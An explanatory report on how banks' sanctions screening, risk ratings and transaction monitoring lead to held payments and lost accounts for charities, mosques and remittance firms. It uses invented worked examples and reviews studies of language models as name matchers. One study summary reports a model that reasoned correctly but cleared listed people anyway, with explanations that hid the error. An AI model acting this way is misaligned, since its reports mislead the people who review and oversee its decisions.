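# Automated financial surveillance and the loss of banking by charities, remittance businesses and religious bodies

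## What banks must check, and which nonprofits it affects

Automated financial surveillance is the use of software to check bank customers and their payments for links to crime. Banks run these checks because the law requires them to. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which here include rules against terrorist financing, require banks to know their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions to the authorities. Sanctions laws bar them from dealing with listed people and organisations. Charities, religious bodies and the firms that send migrants' money home say the checks delay their payments and sometimes cost them their bank accounts, usually without anyone showing they did anything wrong.

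### One payment and three banks

Imagine a small British charity, Aldermoor Relief, that pays for clean water in Yemen. It wants to send $60,000 to a local partner in the city of Taiz, which will hire trucks and pay drivers. The treasurer enters the partner's name, bank details and the reference "water Q3" on the online banking page and presses send.

Aldermoor's own bank makes the first checks. Its file on the charity contains the governing document, the trustees' names, a description of the work and some years of past payments. Sanctions screening software compares the partner's name with lists of people and organisations it is illegal to deal with. Transaction monitoring software searches the account's activity for patterns thought to indicate crime. Either can raise an alert, which goes to a person who decides whether to release the money, ask for documents or hold the payment. Many alerts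 are false positives, meaning that the customer or payment is legitimate.

The British bank probably holds no account with a bank in Yemen, so it uses a correspondent bank, which carries payments for other banks, often across borders or in a foreign currency. Dollar payments usually pass through a bank in the United States, which makes them subject to US sanctions law. The correspondent has never dealt with Aldermoor, because its customer is the British bank, and it knows little about the charity beyond what is in the payment message. If it has a question, it asks the British bank, which asks the charity's treasurer, and the answer goes back the same way.

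The receiving bank, where the partner has its account, screens the payment last, under its own country's law. It also has reason to be careful because its access to dollars depends on the goodwill of its correspondent banks. It may ask the partner for a contract or proof of where the money came from.

Whichever of these banks stops a payment, it looks much the same to Aldermoor's staff, who see that the money has gone out but has not arrived. A charity may therefore blame its own bank when a different one stopped the payment.

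### Due diligence, reports and sanctions

Customer due diligence is the set of checks a bank makes on who a customer is, who controls it, and where its money comes from and goes. In the United States, the duty to make these checks comes largely from the Bank Secrecy Act. The Washington State Legislature, in an appeal to Congress, summarises the Act and its related rules as requiring financial institutions to keep records of transactions, verify customers' identities, maintain anti-money-laundering programmes and report suspicious transactions.

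Banks and charities have long disagreed about how far the checks should reach beyond the customer. A bank clearly has reason to check Aldermoor's trustees. The case for checking its donors and the families who drink the water is less clear, yet banks often ask about them. US regulators have sided with the charities. *Shadow Report Submission to Financial Action Task Force*, by the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group for nonprofits, describes a joint fact sheet from 2020 that suggested banks collect general rather than specific information on donors and recipients. In 2021 the regulators rewrote the nonprofit chapter of the manual that bank examiners use. The new chapter states that banks have no duty to collect information on individual donors or beneficiaries, and that they are "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving nonprofits. According to the Network, the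 2014 version had implied that all nonprofits were high-risk customers, and some examiners still treat parts of the sector that way.

A bank that suspects a customer or a transaction must send the authorities a confidential suspicious activity report, even if it has no proof. Letting the customer learn of the report or of an investigation is an offence known as tipping off. A report is not a finding of guilt, and filing one does not by itself oblige the bank to close the account. But because reports are secret, the bank may be unable to tell Aldermoor why its payment is late, even when a short explanation from the treasurer would settle the matter.

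Sanctions compliance leaves less to judgement. The bank must not make funds available to anyone on the list, and in civil law the payment itself is the breach, whatever the bank knew or intended. Britain adopted this standard, called strict liability, on 15 June 2022. Before then, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), which enforces British sanctions, had to establish that the payer knew of the breach or had reasonable cause to suspect one. WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) describes two penalties that illustrate the change. One, imposed on a technology company in March 2026, concerned two payments to a single entity; the other concerned an equivalent breach involving the same entity. According to both notices, OFSI found no evidence of intent. OFSI did not treat earlier payments to that entity as breaches, because they predated the new standard.

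The argument for strict liability is that governments impose sanctions to keep money from particular people, and money that reaches them by accident is just as useful to them. The rule also means the regulator does not have to prove what a large company "knew". The argument against it is that a bank with sensible controls can still break the law. The British regulator partly addresses this when it sets the penalty. Reed Smith's *Carrot over the stick*, a law firm's commentary on the 2026 rules, notes that the seriousness of a breach still depends partly on intention, knowledge and whether the firm's controls were proportionate to its risk. OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* offers a discount of up to 30% for voluntary disclosure and co-operation.

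The remaining sum can be large. In cases of high seriousness, the baseline is up to 75% of the statutory maximum, according to Baker McKenzie's *UK Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation Expands Enforcement Powers*. OFSI announced in January 2026 that it would double that maximum to the greater of £2 million or the full value of the breach, according to Akin's *UK OFSI Updates Enforcement and Monetary Penalties Guidance*. Sanctions law sets no comparable fine for a bank that wrongly stops a charity's payment.

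American civil penalties for sanctions breaches likewise need no proof of fault. The Charity & Security Network sees a contradiction between this strict liability, which makes banks liable even for an honest mistake about a listed name, and regulators' instruction to weigh the risk of each nonprofit customer and accept some of it. Many sanctions regimes now exempt humanitarian work, notably since the UN Security Council's Resolution 2664 of 2022. This eases the problem only partly, because the exemptions don't apply to AML rules. Aldermoor's payment might be lawful under sanctions law and still set off the bank's transaction monitoring.

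### Recommendation 8

Much of this national law follows a pattern set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989. FATF sets the world's standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its influence comes from assessing each country in a "mutual evaluation" and publishing ratings that governments and banks take seriously, though it cannot fine a bank. FATF (2012) set out the present 40 Recommendations, which it last amended in June 2026. Recommendation 8 deals with nonprofits.

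In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, FATF drew up special recommendations on terrorist financing, according to the Council of Europe's *Non-profit organisations*. One of them covered the nonprofit sector, which it considered open to abuse. FATF feared that terrorists would set up sham charities, use honest ones to move money, or secretly divert funds from them. For years the recommendation described the whole sector as vulnerable. In April 2016 the British Charity Commission's *Regulator alerts charities to international consultation* quoted the wording then in force: "Non-profit organisations are particularly vulnerable", and countries should ensure that nobody can misuse them.

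FATF removed that sentence in June 2016. It had seen governments apply the Recommendation too broadly, and its 2014 study of abuse cases had suggested a narrower problem. Under the new text, countries were to apply "focused and proportionate" measures to the nonprofits they had identified as vulnerable, in line with the risk-based approach, which matches the strength of a control to the size of the risk. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF, an alliance of nonprofits that had lobbied for the change, welcomed it as "a victory for the NPO sector" in *FATF revises Recommendation 8*.

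Despite the change in FATF's wording, a 2021 FATF review found that countries were still imposing intrusive supervision, restricting nonprofits' access to bank accounts, and even dissolving organisations in the name of compliance. Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *FATF & NPOs* attributes this partly to the fact that many governments had already written the restrictions into national law, which the new wording did not change.

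FATF therefore revised the Recommendation again in October 2023. FATF's *Public Consultation on draft amendment text*, which marks the proposed changes against the 2016 version, shows that the words "focused" and "proportionate" were already there, although people often describe the 2023 revision as the one that introduced proportionate measures. The draft added "risk-based". It also put into the Recommendation itself the condition that measures must not unduly disrupt or discourage legitimate nonprofit activity, which had previously been in the explanatory note. Small edits to the note also softened its description of the risk. The draft changed "often cash-intensive" to cash-intensive "in some contexts", and described terrorists as exploiting nonprofits in "some rare cases" rather than "some cases".

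The consultation also covered a list of example measures, such as registration and annual accounts, which some countries had apparently read as compulsory. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, thought the measures reasonable and preferred moving them to a footnote, where fewer readers would think they were compulsory.

The adopted text requires countries to identify the organisations that fall within FATF's definition, assess the terrorist financing risk they face, and have "focused, proportionate and risk-based measures" to deal with it (FATF, 2023). The definition covers bodies that mainly raise or disburse funds for charitable, religious, cultural, educational, social or fraternal purposes, or for other good works. Only a small portion of these may face a high risk. In February 2025, FATF also changed its general Recommendation on risk so that countries must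 allow and encourage simplified checks where risk is lower.

All of this addresses governments. FATF sets out what it expects of banks in a companion document, *Best Practices Paper on Combating the Abuse of Non Profit Organisations* (2023). Banks should not treat all nonprofits as high risk, nor any nonprofit as high risk simply because it works in a cash economy or a country with great humanitarian need. They may refuse or end a relationship case by case where they cannot mitigate the risk, but closing whole classes of account without regard to actual risk is "not consistent with the FATF Standards". The paper lists requiring charities to screen aid recipients as a bad practice, and it notes that algorithms used in customer checks may need human oversight to keep them from perpetuating religious or ethnic bias. Banks are not bound by the paper, but they break the law if they pay a listed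 person.

### How these customers differ from a shop

Normal account activity for charities, remittance businesses and religious bodies differs from that of a corner shop. The shop takes in similar amounts each day, pays the same wholesalers and landlord, has one or two owners, and keeps nearly all its money in the country. This makes it easy for a bank to understand and gives monitoring software a steady baseline for spotting unusual activity.

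A relief charity like Aldermoor may receive half its yearly income in a few weeks, around Ramadan or Christmas or after an earthquake. It then sends large sums abroad quickly, sometimes to a partner it has never paid, because the disaster is in a new place. Its trustees are volunteers, perhaps a dozen, some with family or work in the countries it serves. The bank must identify them and update its file whenever the trustees change.

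Religious bodies have the same seasonal peaks, and they also handle cash. Mosques, churches and temples collect notes and coins from people whose names they do not record, and they collect much more during festivals. A congregation may also raise money for another cause, such as a sister community overseas, and send it on within days. Its officers may change with every annual election.

Remittance businesses send money abroad for migrants and others, and need a bank account to do it. They are usually commercial firms, so Recommendation 8 does not cover them, and FATF has a separate Recommendation on money transfer services. This report covers them alongside nonprofits because they present banks with a similar difficulty. A firm might take £150 each from several hundred customers and combine the sums into one transfer to an agent in Somalia. The bank sees a single large payment to a fragile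 state and has to trust the firm's checks on the senders, whose names are in the firm's records.

None of this conduct is suspicious in itself, though some of it makes abuse easier. In FATF's paper, risk requires both a threat and a vulnerability. Anonymous cash, for example, is a vulnerability that becomes a risk only when someone nearby wants to exploit it. France's 2023 national assessment used similar reasoning and found that most nonprofits pose minimal risk. It singled out associations that send humanitarian money to areas where terrorist groups operate, work in conflict zones, or use a legitimate activity as cover. About 0.2% of French associations are both active abroad and engaged in charitable work.

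That narrowing helps a village choir a good deal but hardly helps Aldermoor. The charity's whole purpose is to pay people in Yemen, which is a risk indicator, so good conduct cannot remove the indicator. The bank can only examine the partner, contracts and receipts more closely, which takes staff time.

### Words for a lost account

De-risking means ending, refusing or restricting business with a customer, or a whole class of customers, instead of managing the risk case by case. Debanking is a wider term for closing or refusing an account for any reason, including fraud, an unprofitable balance or a missing form. The difference lies in the bank's reason, which an outsider often cannot see. If Aldermoor's bank studies the charity's payments to Yemen, finds that the partner cannot account for the money and closes the account, it has debanked the charity without de-risking it. The bank would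 be de-risking if it closed the accounts of every charity that sends money to Yemen. Correspondent banks can also de-risk other banks by dropping all those in a country. FATF's *Non-profit organisations* lists guidance from 2016 that urges correspondents "to manage, rather than avoid" the risks of their relationships with other banks.

A proxy objective is a measurable target pursued in place of the real aim, and it can be met without achieving that aim. The AML rules aim to keep criminal and terrorist money out of the banks. Nobody can count the terrorist payments a bank fails to notice, so the bank may instead track something it can measure, such as its number of high-risk customers. Closing Aldermoor's account would immediately reduce that number, whether or not any of the charity's money had ever been misused.

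## Checking names against sanctions lists

Suppose Aldermoor's partner in Taiz is called the Nejma Relief Society, after an Arabic word for "star", and a sanctions list includes an unrelated body, also invented, called the Najm Relief Society. Nobody at the three banks has heard of either. Whether the $60,000 goes straight through depends on the similarity score the software gives the two names and on each bank's threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert.

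The Wolfsberg Group's *Sanctions Screening Guidance* describes screening as comparing one string of text with another. Banks screen customers when they open an account, and again whenever the lists or the customer's details change. They also screen payments, especially cross-border ones, before the money leaves. Besides the payee's name, the payment check can include the banks along the route, addresses, towns and the free-text reference, so Aldermoor's "water Q3" may be screened too.

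### How a name becomes an alert

The software first cleans the names. It converts capital letters to lowercase, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and expands common abbreviations, so that "Soc." and "Society" are treated as the same word.

A name in another script must also be transliterated. Arabic normally leaves out short vowels, so whoever writes an Arabic name in Latin letters has to supply them, and people in different countries supply different ones. "Nejma", "Najma" and "Nejmeh" are spellings of the same word. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026), who works for a Turkish bank, tested matching software on invented customer records for people on the British and EU sanctions lists, under various spellings. The software found all 200 people when the records used the list's own spelling, and 69% when they used a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name, such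 as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman.

Banks then score the names by fuzzy matching, a family of methods that rate how close two names are when they are not identical. The simplest is edit distance, the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. "Nejma relief society" has 20 characters, counting spaces. Changing the "e" in "nejma" to "a" and deleting that word's last letter gives "najm relief society". Those two edits make the similarity 1 − 2/20, or 90 out of 100.

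Jaro-Winkler, another common method, counts the letters that two words share in roughly the same position, lowers the score if they are out of order, and adds a bonus if the words begin alike. "Nejma" and "najm" share n, j and m, which are three of the five letters in one word and three of the four in the other. All three are in the right order, so the basic score is the average of 3/5, 3/4 and 3/3, or 0.78. The shared first letter raises it to about 0.81. "Relief" and "society" appear in both names, so each scores 1. A program that scores each word and averages the results, as the software vendor Salv does for one of the two scores in its *Sample screening hit*, would give the pair about 94 out of 100.

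Phonetic codes compare words by sound. Soundex, the best known, keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, using the same digit for consonants that sound similar. "Nejma" and "najm" both become N250, so they count as a perfect match.

Much of the similarity comes from the words "relief" and "society", which thousands of charities use. Comparing only "nejma" with "najm" lowers the edit-distance score from 90 to 60. Some vendors correct for this. ComplyAdvantage's *How the Search Algorithm Works* describes giving a matching word more weight the rarer the name is. The company's score also measures something different, the predicted probability that a compliance analyst would escalate the match. If analysts have been escalating harmless charities out of caution, this kind of score will reproduce that caution.

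The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, offers the public a free search tool that matches names using the Jaro-Winkler and Soundex algorithms. OFAC does not recommend a score threshold in *Sanctions List Search Tool*, because each search has its own facts and users must make their own risk assessments. Scores can also change when the tool is updated. OFAC added another algorithm in January 2021 and, in *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021), advised anyone who had tested the old version to test again.

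At a match threshold of 92, a bank that uses edit distance gives the name Nejma Relief Society a score of 90 and lets the payment through, while a bank that averages Jaro-Winkler scores gives it 94 and stops the payment. At a threshold of 85, both banks stop it.

One argument for lowering the threshold is that listed bodies also appear under other spellings. An Egyptian would probably write "Najm" as "Negm". Suppose the listed body opens an account as the Negm Relief Society. Compared with its own list entry, that name scores 89 on edit distance and about 90 on averaged Jaro-Winkler, while the innocent charity scores 90 and 94. With a threshold of 92, the bank using Jaro-Winkler would stop the payment to Aldermoor's partner but pay the listed body. On either measure, any threshold low enough to catch the listed body would also catch the charity.

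A person then reviews the alert. Under the Wolfsberg guidance, an alert is a reason to look further, not in itself a sign of sanctions risk. The reviewer compares the other details that the bank and the list hold, such as address, nationality, and date and place of birth. These are often enough to tell whether an individual is the listed person, but a charity has no date of birth, and a reviewer at a correspondent bank may have only a name and a town. Even a perfect name score doesn't prove that two records refer to the same person. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have the same name. The matching software gave the pair 0.98 out of 1, and only their fathers' names, addresses and identity numbers showed that they were different people.

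Once the reviewer has cleared the Nejma Relief Society, the bank can add it to what the industry calls a "good guys" list, which suppresses the same alert next time. The entry works only at that bank.

### Small error rates and many payments

A bank may think its false positive rate, the share of legitimate payments its filter stops, is low. The rates that follow are illustrative and do not come from any real bank.

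If the filter wrongly stops 2% of the payments of a charity like Aldermoor, which makes 200 a year, the charity should expect 200 × 0.02 = 4 holds a year. The chance that all 200 payments go through is 0.98²⁰⁰, or just under 2%, so the chance of at least one hold is about 98%. If the filter wrongly stops 0.1% of the 24 payments that a village sports club makes each year to a groundsman and a kit supplier, the club's chance of at least one hold is 1 − 0.999²⁴, or about 2%.

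Both the rate and the number of payments contribute to the gap. The charity would still have an 18% chance of a hold during the year at the club's rate of 0.1%, and the club would have a 38% chance at the charity's rate. A bank could truthfully report that 98% of charities' payments go through without a hold, even if nearly every charity of this size had a payment held during the year.

The calculation assumes that errors on different payments are independent, but many payments go to the same recipients. If a partner's name sets off a false alert, a charity that pays that partner every month will set off the same alert every month until someone puts the partner on the good-guys list. The expected number of holds stays the same, but they are concentrated among fewer charities, so the chance of at least one is below 98% and the affected charities have more holds each. Screening by several banks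 increases the number of payments held. If three banks each wrongly stopped 2% of payments, and did so independently, 5.9% of payments would be held at least once, or about 12 a year. Banks screen against similar lists with similar methods, so their errors are not independent, and such a charity would have somewhere between 4 and 12 payments held a year.

### Databases that go beyond the official lists

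A name can set off an alert without appearing on any government's sanctions list. According to OFAC's *Weak Aliases*, a bank that calls OFAC about a possible match must first establish whether the match came from one of OFAC's lists. It may instead have come from a list of politically exposed persons (people in public office and those close to them) or from another body's list that the software also searches.

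Many of these additional names come from commercial databases. The best known is World-Check, which Thomson Reuters owned until 2018, when it passed to a new company, Refinitiv. World-Check's researchers write profiles of people and organisations from public sources, and banks subscribe to it for due diligence. In 2016 its customers included 49 of the world's 50 largest banks, according to Middle East Eye's *London mosque launches legal case to be taken off terrorism database*.

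Abu Hamza, whom a New York court convicted of terrorism offences in 2014, was once an imam at Finsbury Park Mosque in north London. The mosque later reorganised, and the charity that now runs it dates from 2010. In 2014 HSBC wrote to the mosque to say that it would close its account because it fell "outside our risk appetite". The Independent's *HSBC closes bank accounts belonging to Muslim clients in the UK* reported that the bank closed the accounts of several other Muslim clients at about the same time and denied that religion had played any part.

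HSBC would not explain further. The journalist who pursued the story for Middle East Eye found no explanation until the producer of a BBC radio documentary learned of World-Check and looked the mosque up. Its profile was in the category "Terrorism". The mosque learned of this from the BBC in June 2015 and sued for libel. On 1 February 2017 it settled the claim with Thomson Reuters in the High Court. The agreed statement, which appears in Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over “terrorism” allegation* (2017), calls the categorisation "wrong" and attributes it to press reports and allegations from before the reorganisation. Thomson Reuters removed the allegations, apologised and paid legal costs plus damages, which The Baron's *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism' allegation* (2017) puts at £10,000.

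The settlement establishes that the entry was false, that subscribers read it and that the account closure came after its publication, but not that HSBC closed the account because of it. In the court statement, the mosque only "infers" that the closure and the refusals of other banks resulted from the profile. HSBC was not a party to the case and never had to disclose its reasons. Its staff could have read the old press stories about Abu Hamza without using World-Check. They may also have been applying a policy to a type of customer, and the journalist himself wondered whether a government review of the Muslim Brotherhood, begun a few months earlier, had played a part. The best evidence for the mosque's explanation is that several other banks also turned it away, which suggests a shared source, but that source could have been the newspapers rather than World-Check.

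The World Uyghur Congress, a Munich-based group that campaigns against China's treatment of its Uyghur minority, had trouble with payments. It had been on the World-Check database since 2008, and its president, Dolkun Isa, and two other senior members had their own entries, according to Middle East Eye's *Campaigners against Uighur oppression blacklisted on terrorism database*, published in May 2019. The sources for linking them to terrorism included China's state news agency and its Ministry of Public Security, and 13 of the 36 web links in the four profiles no longer worked. In November 2017 a group of Uyghur refugees escaped from a Thai prison into Malaysia, and the Congress tried to send money for their legal fees. Western Union and another transfer service blocked the payment without explanation. Isa said he had been unable to send or receive the organisation's money internationally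 since 2016.

The link to World-Check is weaker here than in the mosque's case. China had obtained an Interpol notice against Isa, according to a joint submission by the Uyghur Human Rights Project and the Congress to a UN rapporteur. Isa learned of the notice in 1999, and Interpol deleted it only in February 2018. A bank could have stopped his payments because of that notice alone. The timing also weakens the link, since Isa's own trouble began eight years after the World-Check listing, although the Congress also reported difficulties going back to 2008. Western Union told Middle East Eye only that it might decline a transaction for a variety of reasons.

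The names do seem to have mattered, however. Another listed member, a lawyer in Canada, said that $5,000 sent to his account had disappeared and that he now used his son's name to send and receive money. If payments go through in the son's name but not in the father's, a name check is a likely cause. It is not known which list the check used.

The World-Check errors were in the entries themselves, not in fuzzy matching. The entry for Finsbury Park Mosque did refer to that mosque, so a bank with perfect matching software would still have raised an alert, and a reviewer who compared the names and addresses would have confirmed the match. World-Check's methods made such errors likely. Middle East Eye's *London mosque case exposes pitfalls of 'terror list' database* reported that World-Check had used Wikipedia as a source for links to suspected terrorism.

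People on World-Check have continued to sue. In April 2026, just before trial, Refinitiv settled a claim brought on behalf of two children who had profiles because their grandfathers had been Serbian politicians. It agreed to remove the profiles, according to Inforrm's *Law and media round up 27 April 2026* (2026). The trial would have been the first time the High Court considered the data protection rule on automated decisions, according to Comsure's *Refinitiv to delete politicians’ [PEP] grandchildren from its World-Check database* (2026). In another case, a man went to court merely to learn who had written his entry (5RB's *Judgment in Tian v Refinitiv Ltd*, 2026).

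### Lawful payments that still stop

So far Aldermoor's partner has had no dealings with anyone on a list. Suppose instead that a local authority owns the water pumps in Taiz and charges for their use, and that its director is on the UN sanctions list. Aldermoor may still be allowed to pay. UN Security Council Resolution 2664 permits payments that are necessary for the timely delivery of humanitarian aid, even if they would otherwise breach a UN asset freeze. It covers UN agencies, nonprofits that receive government funding and take part in UN-coordinated aid plans, and the partners who carry out their work. A small charity that raises its own money may need legal advice on whether it qualifies.

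Even if the exemption covers the payment, the director's name stays on the list and still produces an alert. The payment is lawful because of its purpose, the payer's status and the need for the pumps, but a payment message contains hardly any of this information. The Wolfsberg guidance describes a similar limit for sectoral sanctions, which forbid only certain kinds of business with a named company. Screening for the company's name cannot show a bank whether a payment is for the forbidden kind of business, just as screening for the director's name cannot show whether a payment is for permitted aid.

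The reviewer therefore has to apply the exemption. OFAC's guidance tells reviewers that some transactions with a listed party may be authorised or exempt, and that they should check the regulations. A reviewer at Aldermoor's own bank might settle the question with a phone call, but one at the American correspondent has to send it back through the British bank and may need a lawyer's opinion. The payment is $60,000, and the correspondent earns a small fee on it.

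Several legal systems may also apply at once. An international bank may decide to observe the UN, American, EU and British lists wherever it operates. If a payment exempt from the UN freeze involves someone the United States has listed separately, the bank also needs an American authorisation. An exemption lifts only a legal prohibition, so it has no effect on a bank's internal list or a commercial database. World-Check's "Terrorism" category, for example, was not a legal prohibition.

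### Language models as matchers

Unlike an edit-distance program, a person comparing "Haven Banking Co." with "Havin Bank Limited" can consider what the words mean. Language models can do something similar, and several researchers have tested whether they match names better. The best-known test is *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* by Allen and Hatfield (2025), who were on the staff of the US Federal Reserve Board.

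One study paired each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists with four texts: the identical text, an unrelated one, a variant that still referred to the same thing ("Havin Bank Ltd") and a near miss that did not ("Haven Banking Co."). Eight language models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four developers, scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100, as did several fuzzy matching methods. Another model, GPT-4o, had helped to write the variants and near misses.

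Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models cut false positives by 80% and did equally well on true matches. With fuzzy matching, a higher threshold improved precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be right, but missed many more true matches. The language models scored most pairs near 0 or near 100, so moving the threshold between 80 and 95 made little difference to their results.

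The language models were slow, and the larger ones took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons that the fuzzy methods finished in 0.007 seconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade, in which fuzzy matching dismisses any pair scoring below 45 and accepts any scoring above 98, and a language model checks only the pairs in between. This cut the running time by 45% without losing accuracy.

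These results are encouraging but indirect evidence for a charity working in Yemen. The names and addresses came from ten countries, all in Western Europe, North America or Australasia. Allen and Hatfield left out the names of individuals because of transliteration problems, and they acknowledge that cleaning up text works less well for names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the languages most common on OFAC's lists. The test also counts the near miss "Haven Banking Co." as a different bank because the researchers created it as one. In a real payment, the same name could be a misspelling of Havin Bank, and a model that confidently scored the match near 0 would let the money through.

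Smith and colleagues tested matching on a more varied set of 755,540 pairs of records, drawn from sanctions lists and other public sources in 45 jurisdictions and written in several scripts. For most pairs, human analysts had judged whether the two records described the same entity. Measured by F1, which combines precision with the share of true matches found, conventional matching software scored 91.3% and the best language model 99.0%. More than three-quarters of the pairs were true matches, so a program that answered "match" every time would have scored 87%, only about four points below the conventional software. The conventional software matched too readily, while the language models had trouble with names in different scripts.

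Huyut's test, from November 2026, comes closest to a bank's daily work. Three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, replaced the junior analysts who review the first round of alerts. They applied a written policy to alerts on 12,200 invented customers, of whom 1,200 were people on the British and EU lists. For every 1,000 customers screened, the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent ones to a senior investigator. A simple rule that cleared customers only when their dates of birth conflicted with the list sent 24.4.

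The models also cleared about 2% of the listed people whose alerts they reviewed. Huyut's preregistered safety test required them to miss no more than two percentage points more listed people than the simple rule did. They passed, but Huyut then found that 21 of the invented records had the wrong dates, which made the rule look worse than it was. With those records removed, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed. One treated small discrepancies in dates as conflicts, although the policy told it not to. Another treated names as different when the word order had changed or there was a typing error. The third usually analysed the case correctly but cleared the customer anyway, so anyone reading its explanation would have seen nothing wrong. Huyut recommends leaving dates to an ordinary rule, using the model only to judge names, and having people check a sample of the alerts it dismisses.

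All three models were of moderate size and ran with their reasoning switched off, so stronger ones might do better. But no improvement at this stage can help with a listed person whom the first stage misses, because no analyst or model would ever see that person's file. Fuzzy matching alone missed 31% of listed people with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. When Huyut added embeddings, which turn each name into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how alike two names are, the first stage still missed 26%.

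Better matching would help the Nejma Relief Society, whose only problem is that its name resembles a listed one. It would do much less for a payment that lawfully involves a listed official, because assessing that payment requires knowing its purpose, which the payment message rarely includes. The charity's own bank could give the model the charity's file, but the correspondent bank has no such file. A clearance at one bank also would not carry over to the next.

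Better matching could make things worse for an organisation in Finsbury Park Mosque's position. OpenSanctions, which compiles sanctions data and worked with Smith and colleagues, expects language models to change what counts as a match. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a shift from comparing names towards "narrative matching", which identifies people as friends do in conversation, by details such as where they went to school or whom they used to date. Such details would quickly distinguish two men with the same name, but they would also have tied the mosque more firmly to a profile built on old press stories, and the matching would not have shown that the stories were out of date.

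## Risk scores and the monitoring of transactions

An organisation can raise alerts even if its name resembles nothing on any list, because banks also judge customers by what kind of organisation they are and how money moves through their accounts. Larkfield, an invented example, is an English mosque with seven elected trustees that receives about £15,000 a month, £6,000 of it in cash.

### The rating at the start

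When Larkfield opened its account, the bank gave it a customer risk rating, typically low, medium or high. The research survey *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) describes the rating as a function that turns facts about a customer into a risk class. Banks often use the class to decide how soon to check the customer's details again.

Suppose Larkfield's bank scores four factors from 1 to 3 and takes a weighted average, with legal form and sector counting for 20% each, and countries and cash use for 30% each. Larkfield scores 2 for legal form, because its trustees change often, and 3 for sector, because the bank puts every religious charity in the top band. It scores 1 for countries, because the treasurer said the mosque sent no money abroad, and 3 for cash use. The average is (0.2 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.3 × 3) = 2.2. High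 risk starts at 2.5, so the rating is medium and the bank reviews the file every three years.

If the mosque later starts paying a clinic in Sudan, its country score rises to 3 and its average to 2.8. That makes it a high-risk customer, so the bank reviews it every year and may each time ask for the trustees' identity documents, the accounts and details of partners abroad. If the bank had given the mosque a 1 for sector, as it gives a cricket club, the average after the Sudanese payments would be 2.4 and the rating would still be medium. A blanket sector score can thus come close to the wholesale treatment that FATF advises against, even if no one writes such a policy.

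Banks' customer risk ratings go out of date. McKinsey's *Flushing out the money launderers with better customer risk-rating models* says that banks collect the inputs, such as occupation, salary and the products a customer uses, when the account opens and seldom update them. McKinsey, which has an interest in selling improvements, calls the scores "notoriously inaccurate" and says they often put thousands of low-risk customers in the high-risk class.

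The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members about their work in 2017 for *Getting to Effectiveness*. The banks rated about 2.36 million customers as high risk. The median bank filed suspicious activity reports on roughly 6% of these customers, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3%. A high rating is meant to signal a possibility, so one would not expect reports on most of these customers. Judging whether the rating picks out the right people would require the same percentages for customers with lower ratings.

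### Monitoring rules and a mosque's year

Transaction monitoring begins once the account is in use. Traditionally, it uses a set of rules, each of which raises an alert when a specified condition is met. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) examines a European bank that ran between 70 and 100 such rules.

Some rules use a fixed amount, often one taken from the law. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, American banks must generally report any cash deposit above $10,000, and must file a suspicious activity report when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. People with cash to hide therefore split it into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring, and banks look for runs of deposits just under $10,000. Structuring accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks in the Institute's survey that recorded alerts by type. Other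 rules, according to The Stack, a technology news site, compare a customer's activity with their past activity or with that of similar customers.

Larkfield's bank uses four typical rules, one of them a sterling version of the American cash limit. The rules and amounts here are invented.

| When | What happens | Rule that fires | Evidence that would clear the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramadan (mid-February to mid-March) | £54,000 arrives in 30 days | Credits over 30 days exceed three times the monthly average for the previous six months | The dates of Ramadan, last year's statements, the published accounts |
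| The same weeks | Four Monday cash deposits of £7,000, £8,000, £7,500 and £8,500 | Three cash deposits within 21 days, each below £10,000, add up to more than £20,000 | Counting sheets with two signatures, the insurer's limit on cash kept in the building |
| July | The mosque raises £25,000 for a clinic in Port Sudan and sends £24,000 within the week | More than 80% of a week's credits leave the account in that week | The appeal leaflet, a list of credits showing hundreds of small gifts |
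| July | The clinic is a new payee | A first payment of more than £5,000 goes to a country the bank rates as high risk | The clinic's registration, a signed agreement, the trustees' minutes and, later, receipts |

The cash rule fires twice, on the third and fourth deposits, so the mosque has five alerts in the year. The deposits are below £10,000 because the mosque's insurer won't cover more cash than that overnight, so the treasurer goes to the bank every Monday. A launderer avoiding a reporting limit would produce the same figures.

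The bank could clear the Ramadan alert without contacting anyone, since it holds last year's statements and can look up the date. But the rule will fire again next year, because it compares each month with the previous six, and by the following February those six will not include Ramadan. Comparing the same dates in successive years would help only partly, because Ramadan comes ten or eleven days earlier each year, so its first ten days would still look like a surge. Christmas appeals don't cause this problem because the date is fixed. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) makes the general point that harvests, remittance seasons and public holidays gradually make fixed thresholds less accurate.

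The result also depends on which customers the bank treats as similar. Larkfield's February is ordinary compared with other mosques, but Larkfield looks odd for most of the year if the bank groups it with sports clubs and residents' associations.

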